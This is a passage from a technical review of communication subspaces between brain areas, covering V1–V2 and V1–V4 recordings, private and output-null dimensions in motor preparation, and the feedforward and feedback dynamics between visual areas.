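V2's activity had more dimensions than that of the held-out V1 group (5.0 against 3.7), the opposite of what this explanation requires. Within V1, the number of predictive dimensions was nearly as high as the number in the target's activity, so the relation was about as complex as that activity allowed. For V2, it was less than half the number in the target's activity. Factor analysis and reduced-rank regression count dimensions by different criteria, so an exact match between the two counts would not be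 meaningful in itself. The contrast between the areas is more reliable because both pairs of counts come from the same two methods.

The table gives the average counts from this analysis and from several variants of it.

| Analysis | Dimensions that predict held-out V1 | Dimensions that predict the other area | Held-out V1's own dimensions | The other area's own dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
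| V1–V2, each grating separately | 3.5 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| V1–V2, only sessions with equally close receptive fields | 4.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| V1–V2, held-out V1 neurons chosen for distant receptive fields | 3.7 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| V1–V2, all eight gratings together | 9.7 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| V1–V4, awake monkeys | 1.04 | 0.66 | 1.66 | 1.48 |

The second and third rows control for the positions of receptive fields. The held-out V1 neurons came from the same electrode grid as the source, so their receptive fields were closer to the source's, on average 0.17 degrees of visual angle away compared with 0.58 degrees for V2. Neurons that respond to the same part of the scene might share more patterns of fluctuation. Semedo removed this difference in distance first by keeping only the sessions in which V2 was about as well aligned as V1, and then by taking the V1 targets from one corner of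 the grid. V2 still needed fewer dimensions in both cases. With the corner targets, he could no longer match the firing rates, which is why the two targets' own dimensionalities are closer in that case.

The fourth row confirms the concern that predicting responses to a set of stimuli may take more dimensions than predicting responses to any one of them. Predicting V2's fluctuations across all eight gratings took 5.2 dimensions, more than twice the average for one grating, although some of the rise may come from having eight times as much data. The count for the held-out V1 neurons rose similarly, and predicting V2 still took only about half as many dimensions as V2's own activity contained.

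The low number of dimensions could also arise if the regression predicted only two or three V2 neurons well and used a separate dimension for each. Some V2 neurons were much more predictable than others, with scores between −0.09 and 0.52. Semedo left out the three best-predicted neurons in every data set and refitted the model. The average number of predictive dimensions stayed at 2.20, so the dimensions apply to the V2 population more broadly.

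Nonlinearity was harder to exclude. If V1 affects V2 partly through relations that a weighted sum cannot capture, a linear method could undercount the dimensions for V2 in particular. Semedo subtracted the linear model's predictions, then used distance covariance analysis, which finds dimensions along which two populations depend on each other, linearly or not. Some dependence between V1 and V2 remained, so their relation is partly nonlinear. But the V1 dimensions involved lay within the communication subspace that the linear method had already found. A linear model may therefore identify the right V1 patterns even if it predicts V2 imperfectly.

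### Predictive dimensions and dominant dimensions

The second main finding is that the V1 activity patterns that best predict V2 are not the largest fluctuations in V1. Semedo used factor analysis to find the dominant dimensions of the source V1 neurons. He then predicted each target from the top one, the top two and so on, and counted how many dominant dimensions it took to predict as well as a given number of predictive dimensions. It took only slightly more dominant dimensions than predictive ones for the held-out V1 neurons, but almost always clearly more for V2.

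Reduced-rank regression uses the target's activity to choose its dimensions, so we would expect the dominant dimensions to predict that activity somewhat less well. The held-out V1 group again provides the baseline, because the predictive dimensions were chosen the same way there but predicted activity only slightly better than the dominant ones.

To compare the two sets of predictive dimensions directly, Semedo et al. removed the source activity along certain dimensions and predicted the targets from what was left. They reported the resulting accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy before removal.

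| Dimensions removed from the source activity | Accuracy left for V2 | Accuracy left for held-out V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Those that predict V2 | about 0 | 0.31 |
| The same number of those that best predict held-out V1 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Removing the dimensions of source activity that predict V2 eliminated the prediction of V2, which mainly confirms that the procedure works. The source neurons could still predict nearly a third of what they had originally predicted in V1. The activity behind this remaining prediction varies together across V1 neurons but has no measurable linear relation to the recorded V2 neurons.

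The separation is only partial. Removing V1's leading dimensions reduced the accuracy of the V2 prediction by about three quarters, so the patterns that predict V2 and those that predict V1 overlap considerably. The source activity in these recordings also reflects signals traveling in both directions. Semedo, Jasper and colleagues later reported in *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity* (2021) that the two directions involve different patterns.

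These dimensions come from fluctuations around the average response. Semedo tested whether they also relate to the visual signal by using the subspace fitted to the fluctuations to predict V2's full responses, including the part that the gratings cause. It reached 85 per cent of the accuracy of a subspace fitted to the full responses, while subspaces of the same size fitted to shuffled data reached 16 per cent. Because fluctuations make up a large part of the full responses, he also simulated activity in which the average responses were the only link between V1 and V2. The subspace from the fluctuations still reached 73 per cent, against 25 per cent for the shuffled version. At least for gratings, V1's fluctuations and its stimulus responses relate to V2 through much the same dimensions.

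### Why a small number of projecting neurons is not enough

Only some neurons in V1's output layers send axons to V2, so the regression might find few dimensions because few of the recorded neurons connect to V2. In that case, a handful of V1 neurons should have large weights and the rest weights near zero. Semedo found a broad spread of weights, with no sign of two separate groups.

He also simulated a source of 10,000 neurons and connected only 5 per cent of them, with random weights, to a target of 30 neurons. Regression on 100 source neurons, only about five of which projected to the target, identified 15.6 dimensions on average, compared with 15.2 when all 10,000 neurons projected. Unconnected neurons can help to predict the target because they vary together with connected ones, so having few projecting neurons hardly limits the number of dimensions identified.

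In these simulations, the dominant dimensions predicted the target almost as well as the predictive ones, unlike in the V2 recordings. Semedo reproduced both findings only by building every target neuron's weights from the same five basic patterns. The estimated rank then fell to 4.6, and the dominant dimensions predicted less well. The simulations thus favour a restriction on the pattern of weights over one on the number of connected cells. They don't identify what would impose this restriction in the cortex, and they cover only random wiring, which real projections may not resemble.

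### Distant receptive fields, natural movies and awake monkeys

Five further sessions in anaesthetised animals show that a low rank can occur without a mismatch between V1's predictive and dominant dimensions. The V2 receptive fields lay on average 3.7 degrees away from those in V1, which makes direct connections less likely. V1 predicted only 6 per cent of V2's variability, and one dimension was enough in 29 of the 40 data sets. V1's dominant dimensions predicted V2 about as well as the predictive ones. A single broad fluctuation that reaches both areas would produce this result, so a low rank is stronger evidence when it occurs with the mismatch than when it occurs alone.

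Semedo also analysed responses to a more complex stimulus than gratings, a 30-second natural movie shown 300 times to one anaesthetised monkey. The recording contained 130 neurons in V1 and 18 in V2. He analysed the movie as a whole and in segments as short as one second. Predicting V2 activity from V1 again took fewer dimensions than the V2 activity itself contained, while predicting held-out V1 neurons took about as many dimensions as their activity contained.

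The test in awake animals used another pair of directly connected areas, V1 and V4. Two monkeys judged the orientation of a grating shown for 200 milliseconds and reported their judgement with an eye movement, while 48-electrode arrays recorded from both areas. Semedo randomly split the V1 neurons in half to make a source and a held-out target, and drew as many V4 neurons as there were in the target. He subtracted the mean response to each grating, pooled the responses across gratings, and used 200-millisecond bins.

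The two targets differed in how complex and how predictable their activity was, so he used a subset of 32 of the 145 sessions, chosen so that both measures had similar distributions in V1 and V4. In this subset, predicting V4 took 0.66 dimensions on average and predicting V1 took 1.04 (last row of the first table). An average below one means that the method often found no reliable dimension. In sessions where both targets had more than two dimensions of their own, the averages were 1.04 for V4 and 1.56 for V1.

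The difference is in the same direction as for V1 and V2, but it is small. A likely reason is that these sessions had an average of only 16 V1 neurons, so a typical source contained about eight after the split. When Semedo reduced the V1–V2 recordings to the same population sizes and used the same bins, the difference between V2 and V1 shrank to about the same size. The V4 result therefore makes it unlikely that the finding depends on anaesthesia, but it does not show how many dimensions an awake brain uses.

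### Mice, and areas beyond the visual cortex

When the 2019 study appeared, Yu noted that researchers had so far examined the idea only in visual and motor cortex (Durham, 2019, *Researchers Discover Information Bottlenecks Between Brain Areas*). Later work covers more areas and another species, but much of it addresses a somewhat different question.

*Geometry of inter-areal interactions in mouse visual cortex* (Iyer, Siegle and colleagues, 2022) analysed public recordings from the Allen Institute, covering 5,686 neurons across 19 sessions. Probes recorded from up to six visual areas at once in awake mice, whose heads were fixed while they stood or ran on a wheel. The mice saw 120 gratings, each flashed about 50 times for 250 milliseconds at a time.

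Iyer and colleagues fitted a linear model for every neuron in the visual areas, predicting its activity in 10-millisecond bins from the stimulus and all the other neurons in the recording. The median correlation between prediction and test data was 0.163, compared with 0.009 after shuffling. They then collected the weights from one area to another into a matrix and measured the angles between the leading source dimensions of different matrices. Two subspaces are aligned at 0 degrees and orthogonal at 90 degrees.

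In the same study, the dimensions of each source area that predict its own neurons differed from those that predict another area's neurons. The angles between them were larger than the angles between two estimates of the same interaction from different blocks of the experiment, so estimation error alone doesn't explain the difference. Estimating the interactions with Semedo's method gave qualitatively similar angles. Earlier work found that V1 uses different patterns for V1 and V2, and this result extends that finding to six areas in an awake animal. It doesn't extend the finding about rank, because an angle measures how two subspaces are oriented relative to each other, not how many dimensions the interaction needs.

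Iyer and colleagues also found that the subspaces for two outside targets were more similar to each other than to the subspace for interactions within the source area. This was true of all six areas, except that in V1 the difference was not significant for the first of the two angles they compared. The same analysis showed no significant difference of this kind in PredNet, an artificial neural network that predicts the next frame of a video, so the method doesn't automatically produce the pattern in every network with connections within and between its modules.

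*Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* (2025) examines which activity one sensorimotor area passes to another. Two macaques walked along a corridor, over a ladder, up and down stairs, over obstacles and on a treadmill. Implanted arrays wirelessly transmitted signals from the leg regions of the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, the primary motor cortex and the primary somatosensory cortex. Each monkey completed seven sessions, with an average of 11 to 21 neurons recorded per area.

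The study divides each area's activity into a part that stays the same across the five tasks and a part that changes with the task. The changing part was larger in the premotor cortex, but the constant part dominated communication between the premotor and motor cortex. As in the second V1–V2 finding, the target follows something other than the source's main activity. But this compares two kinds of premotor activity, so it doesn't show whether the link to the motor cortex has a lower rank than interactions within the premotor cortex. Activity in both areas also follows the rhythm of the steps, and this shared rhythm could contribute to the constant part even if no signal passes between them.

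In the widest survey so far, reported in a conference abstract, Karimi and Orlandi (2026) applied reduced-rank regression to Allen Institute recordings from 54 mice that were detecting changes in images. They tested all pairings of six visual areas, a visual part of the thalamus and a part of the hippocampus. Prediction stopped improving after "only a few" dimensions, and it was less accurate for the thalamus and hippocampus than for the visual cortex. The strength of prediction between areas also differed significantly from the strength of their anatomical connections. The abstract doesn't state the number of dimensions or compare these results with predictions of held-out neurons in the source area. It therefore shows that a few dimensions are enough to predict activity across many pairs of areas, but not that interactions between areas need fewer dimensions than interactions within them.

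## Private dimensions and what a downstream area cannot see

*Measuring Stimulus Information Transfer Between Neural Populations through the Communication Subspace* (Weiss and Coen-Cagli, 2024) defines a source population's private subspace as the null space of the fitted map to its target, so activity within that subspace has no effect on the predicted target activity.

In a real recording, the zero is partly a product of the method, because capping the rank removes the weakest contributions from the fit. The source dimension may have no weight on the target, a weight too small to detect, or a large weight but very little variation in the source's activity along it. The table compares these possibilities for one target neuron with a noise variance of 16, recorded in 4,000 time bins.

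| Reason the dimension looks private | Weight | Source variance | Variance added to the target | Change in the target if the source changes by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weight | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Undetectably small weight | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.5 |
| Too little activity | 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 20 |

When source dimensions are uncorrelated, the standard error of a weight is the noise's standard deviation divided by the product of the source's standard deviation and the square root of the number of bins. For the weight of 0.05, this is 4/(1 × 63), or about 0.06, so we cannot distinguish the weight from zero with this recording. The recording would need 25,600 bins for the weight to equal two standard errors.

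The weight of 2 is about three times its standard error, so an unrestricted regression would probably detect it. But the dimension accounts for only 0.25% of the target's variance, so reduced-rank regression would drop it before almost any other dimension. If a new task made the source vary strongly along this dimension, the target would respond immediately, without any synaptic change.

Wu and Pillow describe the target as unaffected by perturbations orthogonal to the communication subspace. This is true of the fitted model, but true of the cortex only if the weights are really zero. In Semedo's recordings, some of V1's largest fluctuations predicted V2 poorly. For those fluctuations, this rules out one alternative to zero weights, which is that there was too little activity to reveal an effect on V2.

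*Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* uses "private" differently, to mean the higher-dimensional subspace that neurons within one area use to communicate with each other. A dimension could be private in that sense and still affect V2, because the V1 patterns that predict V1 activity overlap with those that predict V2 activity.

### Private to which target?

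V1 projects to both V2 and V4, so a V1 pattern with no effect on V2 may still affect V4. According to Weiss and Coen-Cagli, a source can signal to one target without disturbing another if the subspace private to the second target lies inside the communication subspace of the first. Semedo's three-neuron example meets this condition because its private subspace is a single line.

When a source population is large and its maps to two target areas are low-rank, the private dimensions for one target cannot all fit within the communication subspace for the other. In Weiss and Coen-Cagli's simulations, for example, 50 source neurons and a rank of 5 leave 45 private dimensions, too many to fit within a 5-dimensional subspace. But signalling selectively to the first target requires only one activity pattern that the map to the second target cancels and the map to the first does not. Such a pattern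 exists unless the first target's communication subspace lies entirely within the second's.

A dimension can also be private with respect to all of a source area's targets. If a source of 1,000 neurons projects to ten areas through five dimensions each, the ten subspaces together span at most 50 dimensions, so at least 950 affect none of the ten areas. A recording from V1 and V2 alone can't show whether a V1 dimension that doesn't affect V2 affects another area.

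### Preparing a movement without making it

The idea of private dimensions grew out of research on reaching. When a monkey knows where it will reach but has to wait for a signal, its motor cortex activity changes well before its arm moves. It is puzzling that this early activity doesn't move the arm, because the primary motor cortex (M1) and the dorsal premotor cortex both project to the spinal cord.

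*Cortical Preparatory Activity* (Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, 2010) found that a neuron's preferred reach during preparation was a poor guide to its preferred reach during movement. This conflicted with a common assumption that preparatory activity is a weaker version of movement activity, below the threshold for moving. The paper proposed that preparation sets the starting state of a dynamical system, whose later activity produces the movement.

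Another possibility was that inhibitory neurons gate the output, blocking it until it is time to move. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution*, an earlier study from the same line of research, did not find such neurons, though it noted that they might be rare or hard to record. It also pointed out that the cortex might not need a gate, because many premotor patterns would produce exactly the same activity in M1, and preparation could be confined to patterns that do not change that activity.

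Matthew Kaufman and colleagues tested this idea in *Cortical activity in the null space* (2014). They recorded from the premotor cortex, M1 and the arm muscles while monkeys made straight and curved reaches after a delay. They modelled muscle activity as a weighted sum of neural activity. To keep the fit manageable, they first reduced the neural activity to six dimensions and the muscle activity to three. A map from six dimensions to three has a null space of at least three dimensions. They called these dimensions output-null, and the three dimensions orthogonal to them output-potent.

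Kaufman and colleagues tested whether preparatory activity lies mostly along the output-null dimensions. They measured how much preparatory activity differed between planned reaches along each set of dimensions, then divided the output-null amount by the output-potent amount, correcting for general differences in activity between the two sets. This tuning ratio would be 1 if preparation favoured neither set. It was above 1, so preparatory activity lay mainly where its effects on the muscles cancel.

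The muscles are still during preparation, so a correct linear readout must give a nearly constant output then. Kaufman and colleagues fitted the readout to neural activity during movement, and its output was also nearly constant during preparation. If preparatory activity were just a weaker copy of movement activity, the same readout would have predicted a weaker copy of the muscle activity.

When the analysis was repeated with M1 as the target instead of the muscles, much of the premotor cortex's preparatory activity lay in dimensions that were output-null with respect to M1. This largely explains why M1 is less active than the premotor cortex during preparation. This second comparison is the closest precursor of the V1–V2 work, because source and target are both cortical areas.

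*Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* extends the approach to many brain regions in mice that responded by licking. It defines a region's movement dimensions as those whose activity best matches that of the brainstem nuclei that drive licking, and its movement-null dimensions as those orthogonal to them. It describes orthogonal dynamics across the brain around the time of the action. However, because the movement dimensions are defined by similarity of activity, a region could have them without sending any signal to the nuclei.

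Other researchers doubt that the null space is the whole explanation, or that it applies to every kind of movement. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on *Cortical activity in the null space*, argued that the model appears to contradict some earlier results. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied the part of the frontal cortex that controls smooth pursuit, the eye movement that follows a moving object. They found that changes in firing there during preparation predicted the movement, and they consider this evidence against the null-space explanation.

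They propose instead that the output of this area sets a gain, a factor by which the brain multiplies visual motion signals. Raising the gain while the animal looks at a stationary point produces no movement, because there is no motion signal to multiply. If so, activity along a dimension that strongly affects movement can have no visible effect while the motion signal is zero. The absence of a response during preparation therefore does not establish that the activity is output-null. The arm result also relies on the readout that Kaufman and colleagues fitted during movement, and a similar test on pursuit would have to allow for multiplication.

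### Null and potent modes in a model and in V1–V2 recordings

*Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* (Thivierge and Pilzak, 2022) examines whether simpler measurements could reveal private dimensions. The study simulates 100 sender units connected to 100 receiver units. It uses singular value decomposition to split the sender's activity into 100 patterns, or modes, and calculates connection weights that transmit some modes (potent) and cancel the others (null).

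In a version of the model with three neurons in each area, the sender's dominant mode was null. Activating it left the receiver silent, while activating a potent mode produced a response, even though the sender's activity had a similar distribution in both cases. In the larger model, the share of null modes ranged from 1 to 100 per cent, with 100 runs at each setting. This share had almost no relation to the average correlation strength between the areas (r = −0.09), connection strength (0.10) or firing rate (−0.02). Only the sparsity of the connections varied with it. Two areas could therefore show the same average correlation whether most of the sender's modes are null or most are potent.

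Thivierge and Pilzak devised the null ratio to estimate the share of null modes from data. They project the sender's modes onto the null space of the connection weights and onto the potent dimensions, then compare the sizes of the two projections. In simulations, the plain ratio didn't grow in proportion to the true share, so they added two corrections. The measure requires equal numbers of neurons in the two areas, because a larger sender would automatically have extra null modes. With 100 neurons, one second of activity was enough for a reliable estimate, but with 10 neurons the error stayed high however long the simulation ran.

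They then applied the measure to the session from Semedo's recordings with 111 V1 neurons and 37 V2 neurons. They drew two groups of 37 neurons from V1, used one as the source, and compared its link to V2 with its link to the other V1 group. More than half of the V1–V2 modes were null. Within V1, the ratios fell into two clusters, and in many trials fewer than half of the modes were null.

The direction of this difference agrees with Semedo's result, but the numbers should be read with caution. Thivierge and Pilzak's regressions explained 96 per cent of V2's variance, whereas Semedo's explained about 15 per cent on held-out data. Thivierge and Pilzak fitted smoothed activity from individual trials, and a 1.28-second grating contains only about 13 separate 100-millisecond windows. With 37 source neurons, a regression can closely fit so few independent samples even if the two areas have no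 reliable link. The difference between the two targets is therefore more informative than either ratio alone.

They also describe the potent spaces of the two links as similar because a one-sided test gave p = 0.999. A value that close to 1 suggests a difference in the direction opposite to the one tested.

Anaesthesia could add to the null space, since it produces broad fluctuations across the cortex. Thivierge and Pilzak think this is not enough to explain it, because such fluctuations usually have only one dimension. They find it more plausible that gratings are simple enough for a few dimensions to encode them. This fits Semedo's finding that interactions needed more dimensions when he analysed longer movie segments, but no experiment has yet directly compared simple and complex stimuli to test this.

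### What private dimensions could be for

Some private dimensions are unavoidable, so finding them doesn't show that they have a function. Researchers have proposed several.

One use of private dimensions is local computation, because an area may need intermediate results that would only interfere with processing in the areas that receive its output. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review of the motor research, describes output-null activity as essential to the overall computation although it doesn't drive movement directly. According to Kao and Hennequin's *Null Ain't Dull*, only a fraction of the neurons involved in reaching for a cup directly determine the movement. The rest can take many different patterns of activity as long as that fraction produces the right output.

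Many source patterns can thus lead to the same target activity. *Constraints on neural redundancy* (Hennig et al., 2018) calls this neural redundancy. It may be useful when an animal has to judge an object's colour and ignore its orientation, because activity that differs only with orientation should lead to the same judgement. It could also let the source's activity drift over time without affecting the target, provided that the drift stays in the null space.

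The best-supported function of private dimensions is holding a signal back until it is needed. In the reaching experiments, the null activity has an identifiable function, and the recordings show when the signal is released. There is no comparable evidence for V1. Semedo's anaesthetised monkeys had no task, so those recordings don't show that V1 was holding anything back from V2.

Private dimensions could also keep large fluctuations from spreading. Weiss and Coen-Cagli examine how well this works, using linear Fisher information to measure how accurately a linear readout of the population could distinguish two similar stimuli. In symbols,

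J = dᵀΣ⁻¹d

where d is the change in the average response per unit of change in the stimulus, and Σ is the covariance of the trial-to-trial fluctuations. Along a single dimension, J is the squared signal divided by the noise variance. A signal of 2 with a variance of 4 gives J = 1.

Suppose this is the only predictive dimension, and the source also has a private fluctuation with a variance of 100. If the fluctuation is exactly orthogonal to the predictive dimension, none of it reaches the target. If it is tilted by 10 degrees towards the predictive dimension, about 3 per cent of its variance leaks in, which raises the noise variance from 4 to about 7 and lowers J to 0.57. A larger private fluctuation must be closer to orthogonal to the communication subspace to keep the leak equally small.

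Weiss and Coen-Cagli used simulations to show a less obvious route for such leakage. They gave 50 source neurons different preferences for stimulus orientation and connected them to 50 target neurons through a map of rank 5. In 1,000 simulated populations, they then increased the part of the stimulus response in the private subspace by half while holding the noise fixed. Information in the source rose, and information in the target stayed the same.

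In real neurons, though, variance tends to rise with firing rate. When Weiss and Coen-Cagli included this, the same change in private activity tended to reduce the information in the communication subspace and in the target. The stronger responses raised average firing rates, which increased noise in many directions, including the predictive ones. An area may therefore be unable to add a strong private signal without degrading what it relays, although this depends on geometry, since noise that increases at right angles to the signal can do little harm.

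The simulations also show that orthogonal dimensions need not be independent. Suppose a predictive and a private dimension each carry a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between their noise. Each dimension alone gives J = 1, but the two together give J = 1.33 rather than 2, because their information overlaps.

If only the predictive dimension carries the signal, the joint value of J is still 1.33, because a readout with access to both dimensions could use the private one to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. The target receives only the predictive dimension, so its J is 1. A private dimension can therefore be useful to the source even when it contains no signal.

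A target also has private dimensions, along which the source cannot change the target's activity. Weiss and Coen-Cagli added noise to the simulated target and found that it reduced the information received from the source only if it lay along the patterns that the source could drive. Much stronger noise in the orthogonal directions had no effect. A target could use this to filter out one source while still receiving information from another, if the two drove separate patterns. All of these results come from simulated populations, so they describe what the geometry permits rather than what V1 and V2 do.

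### Where the definition runs into difficulty

A dimension can be private at one moment and affect the target at the next. Let a be the activity along a predictive dimension and b the activity along a private one. The target's activity y equals a, but connections within the source gradually turn b into a:

a(t + 1) = 0.8a(t) + 0.5b(t)

b(t + 1) = 0.8b(t)

If a starts at 0 and b at 4, then y is 0 at first, 2 after one step and 3.2 after two. A regression that pairs source and target at the same moment gives b no weight, but one that pairs the source with the target one step later gives b a weight of 0.5. The choice of delay therefore affects which dimensions the analysis classifies as private, as well as how well it predicts.

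For a pattern v to remain without effect, the target's weights must cancel it now and also cancel everything it turns into. If the matrix A describes how the source's activity changes from one step to the next, the requirement is

Wᵀv = 0, WᵀAv = 0, WᵀA²v = 0, and so on.

Control theorists call a pattern of activity unobservable if it affects the output neither immediately nor later. Preparatory activity in the motor cortex must eventually affect the output, since its purpose is to bring about a movement. "Output-null" therefore means that the activity doesn't drive the muscles yet.

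Keeping activity in the null space during preparation takes some control. In the circuit model in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, the best strategy for quickly reaching the right starting state takes activity slightly outside the null space early in preparation. Without a further gate, this would make the hand drift. Adding a penalty for early movement to the model's objective can prevent the drift, but the model then needs continuous feedback, because a fixed sequence of commands could not contain the growth of activity that causes movement.

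Linear regression can also misclassify a dimension as private when the target depends on it nonlinearly. If a target neuron's activity is y = (x1 − x2)², a fluctuation of 1 along x1 − x2 raises y by 1, and so does a fluctuation of −1. The two effects cancel in the regression, so the dimension appears private although every fluctuation along it changes the target. Weiss and Coen-Cagli acknowledge that strong nonlinearity could make their method underestimate the information transmitted. They cite simulations in which reduced-rank regression predicted the activity of a second layer of neurons poorly, even though that activity followed the first layer's. *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*, the published version of the simulation work, attributes the poor prediction to a mismatch between the shared fluctuations of the two areas.

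The linear approximation is better when activity fluctuates only slightly around a fixed response, but the conclusions then apply to a narrower range of conditions. A dimension may be private while a monkey views one grating but predictive when another stimulus brings the target neurons closer to their thresholds.

Including unrecorded target neurons can shrink the private subspace but never enlarge it. A V1 pattern is private with respect to all of V2 only if it has zero weight on every V2 neuron, and any added neuron might have a nonzero weight. The recordings averaged 22 V2 neurons per matched group, which is a tiny sample of V2. Recording more neurons could disprove that a pattern is private, but could never fully confirm it.

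The low rank gives some reason to think that the recorded neurons' unrecorded neighbours draw on the same few patterns. This is less likely for V2 neurons in other layers or with other receptive fields, which the electrodes did not sample.

Finally, an indirect route through a third area can cancel a pattern's direct effect on its target. Suppose a V1 pattern has a direct weight of 1 on a V4 neuron. It also has a weight of 2 on a V2 neuron, which has a weight of −0.5 on the same V4 neuron. The total effect is 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0, so the pattern looks private in a regression from V1 to V4, although both routes are transmitting it. Silencing V2 would expose the direct effect. Because the route through V2 takes longer, short time bins might also show a brief response in V4 before the second signal arrives.

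A V1 activity pattern with no direct weight on V4 will still predict V4 activity if it reaches V4 through V2. The premotor cortex likewise projects to the spinal cord both directly and through M1, so a premotor pattern that is output-null with respect to M1 could still reach the muscles by the direct route, unless it is also null with respect to the spinal cord.

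## Whether the subspace changes with direction, attention and context

A dimension stays private only while the map from source to target stays the same. Most of the regressions described so far fit one map to all the data for a stimulus, so they average over any changes in that map. But when an animal shifts its attention, or when a visual area starts receiving feedback, the same neurons may need to affect their targets differently from one moment to the next.

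### Three ways to change what reaches the target

Communication could change because the subspace rotates, so that the target follows different source patterns. It could also change within a fixed subspace if the source produces more of its activity along the predictive dimensions, as Kohn suggested. The remaining possibility is a change in gain, where the subspace and the source activity stay the same but activity along a predictive dimension has a larger effect on the target.

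All three changes in the table can improve prediction by the same amount. Suppose a source has two uncorrelated dimensions, *a* and *b*, with variances of 4 and 16, and a target neuron's activity equals *a* plus noise with a variance of 12. The source explains 4/(4 + 12), or 25 per cent, of the target's variance. Each change raises this to 57 per cent.

| Change | Variance of a and b | Target activity | R² with new weights | R² with the old weights | R² with the old weights, rescaled |
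|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 16 | a + noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The subspace rotates | 4, 16 | b + noise | 0.57 | −0.14 | 0 |
| More activity in a fixed subspace | 16, 4 | a + noise | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Higher gain | 4, 16 | 2a + noise | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The rank is 1 in every row, so counting dimensions doesn't distinguish these cases. A better test is how well the weights fitted before the change predict activity after it. The weights fail after a rotation and predict perfectly if more activity has moved into the subspace. After a change in gain, they lose some accuracy, which a single scale factor restores.

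The distinction is less clear in a nonlinear circuit. A neuron responds weakly to its input near its threshold and more steeply above it, so a shift in its average activity changes the slope that a linear regression fits. The fitted gain then changes even though the synapses haven't. If the slope changes more for some target neurons than for others, the fitted target patterns change as well.

### Feedforward and feedback periods

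Semedo's original regression used no delay, so it mixed signals travelling in both directions. Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2022), in *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas*, reanalysed the same five sessions with a delay between the areas. They took an 80-millisecond window of activity from each area, shifted one window relative to the other, and applied canonical correlation analysis at each delay:

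C(t, d) = the largest correlation between X(t)a and Y(t + d)b, over all V1 patterns a and V2 patterns b

Here t is the time within the trial, and d is the delay, which is positive if the V2 window comes later. If C is larger at positive delays than at negative ones, V1 leads.

V1 led V2 shortly after a grating appeared. In an example session, the correlation 160 milliseconds after onset was highest when V2 lagged V1 by 3 milliseconds. This lead faded while the grating stayed on the screen. During the spontaneous activity that followed, when the screen was blank, V2 led V1, and the correlation peaked broadly at a lag of about 15 milliseconds. The areas were least correlated just after the grating appeared and most correlated during the blank period.

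These leads are slight imbalances between the two directions. Semedo and colleagues subtracted the area under the curve at negative delays from the area at positive delays, then divided by the sum of the two. The result averaged −0.040 for spontaneous activity, so the side on which V2 leads had 52 per cent of the area. Still, the shift towards feedback occurred in all five sessions.

The shift was larger between V1 and V4 in two awake monkeys that were simply looking at a fixed point while gratings appeared for 200 milliseconds. About 75 milliseconds after onset, the correlation was highest when V4 lagged V1 by about 25 milliseconds, but by 125 milliseconds V4 led. The ratio fell from 0.088 to −0.038, and the change was significant in each of the five sessions.

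V1 responds to a new grating before V2 does, which could look like a lead even if the areas did not interact. To test this, Semedo and colleagues again shuffled the trials between the areas, which leaves each area's response times unchanged. Shuffling removed both the early lead and its later reversal. The reversal was also absent when they split one area's neurons into two groups and treated the groups as separate areas.

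Feedforward connections mostly link neurons that respond to the same part of the scene, while feedback connections are less precise. Consistent with this anatomy, the sharp early peak was missing in the five sessions with distant receptive fields, but the later shift towards feedback remained. The early peak's delay of 2 to 3 milliseconds also matches the travel time between V1 and V2, which makes a direct connection likely. The feedback peak is too broad to support the same conclusion, and Semedo and colleagues acknowledge that it could reflect indirect paths or shared feedback from more distant areas.

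### Different patterns in the two periods

To test whether the two directions use the same patterns, Semedo and colleagues fitted V1–V2 dimensions in one part of the trial and measured how much correlation they captured in another. They divided this by the correlation captured by dimensions fitted in that second part. A ratio of 1 means that both sets of dimensions capture the same amount of correlation.

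| Period in which the dimensions were fitted | Tested early in the response | Tested in the middle | Tested late | Tested in spontaneous activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the response | 1 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Late in the response | 0.64 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Spontaneous activity | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1 |

Dimensions from the early, feedforward period captured only about a third of the available correlation in spontaneous activity. The old dimensions mostly became less correlated, rather than new ones appearing that captured a lot more. Changes in the dominant dimensions of V1 or V2 alone could also affect this comparison, so the analysis kept the test period's covariance within each area and swapped only the patterns linking the two areas.

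These results favour rotation over a change in activity or gain, but they don't show that direction is the cause. In the V1–V2 recordings, V2 led during the period without a stimulus, so either the change in direction or the lack of a stimulus could have changed the patterns. Dimensions from early in the response also transferred poorly to its later part, when neither area clearly led.

The V1–V4 recordings separate the two explanations better, because V4 began to lead V1 while the neurons were still responding to the grating. Dimensions from the first 100-millisecond segment of the response captured only 0.27 of the correlation in the next. The V1–V2 dimensions captured 0.62 over the same segments, and the direction of that interaction changed more slowly. The comparison supports a link between direction and pattern, although the two data sets also differ in anaesthesia and the areas recorded.

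The same neurons took part in the feedforward and feedback periods, and the analysis found none that specialised in one direction. The two periods therefore differ in how the neurons' activity combines, as in the earlier example with (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Semedo and colleagues suggest that this arrangement could solve a problem for feedback, which can't correct what V1 represents if it is too weak and could produce hallucinations if it is too strong. Feedback along separate dimensions could be strong in V1 without directly changing the activity that V1 sends on.

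### Signals that flow both ways at once

Comparing periods of a trial shows which area leads overall, but signals probably travel in both directions all the time. DLAG ("delayed latents across groups") assigns a direction to each shared pattern instead of to each period. *Uncovering motifs of concurrent signaling across multiple neuronal populations* (Gokcen, Jasper and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and extends it to three or more areas.

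DLAG treats the recorded activity as a mixture of a few hidden time courses, called latent variables. For area m at time t, the model is

y_m(t) = C_m x_m(t) + d_m + noise

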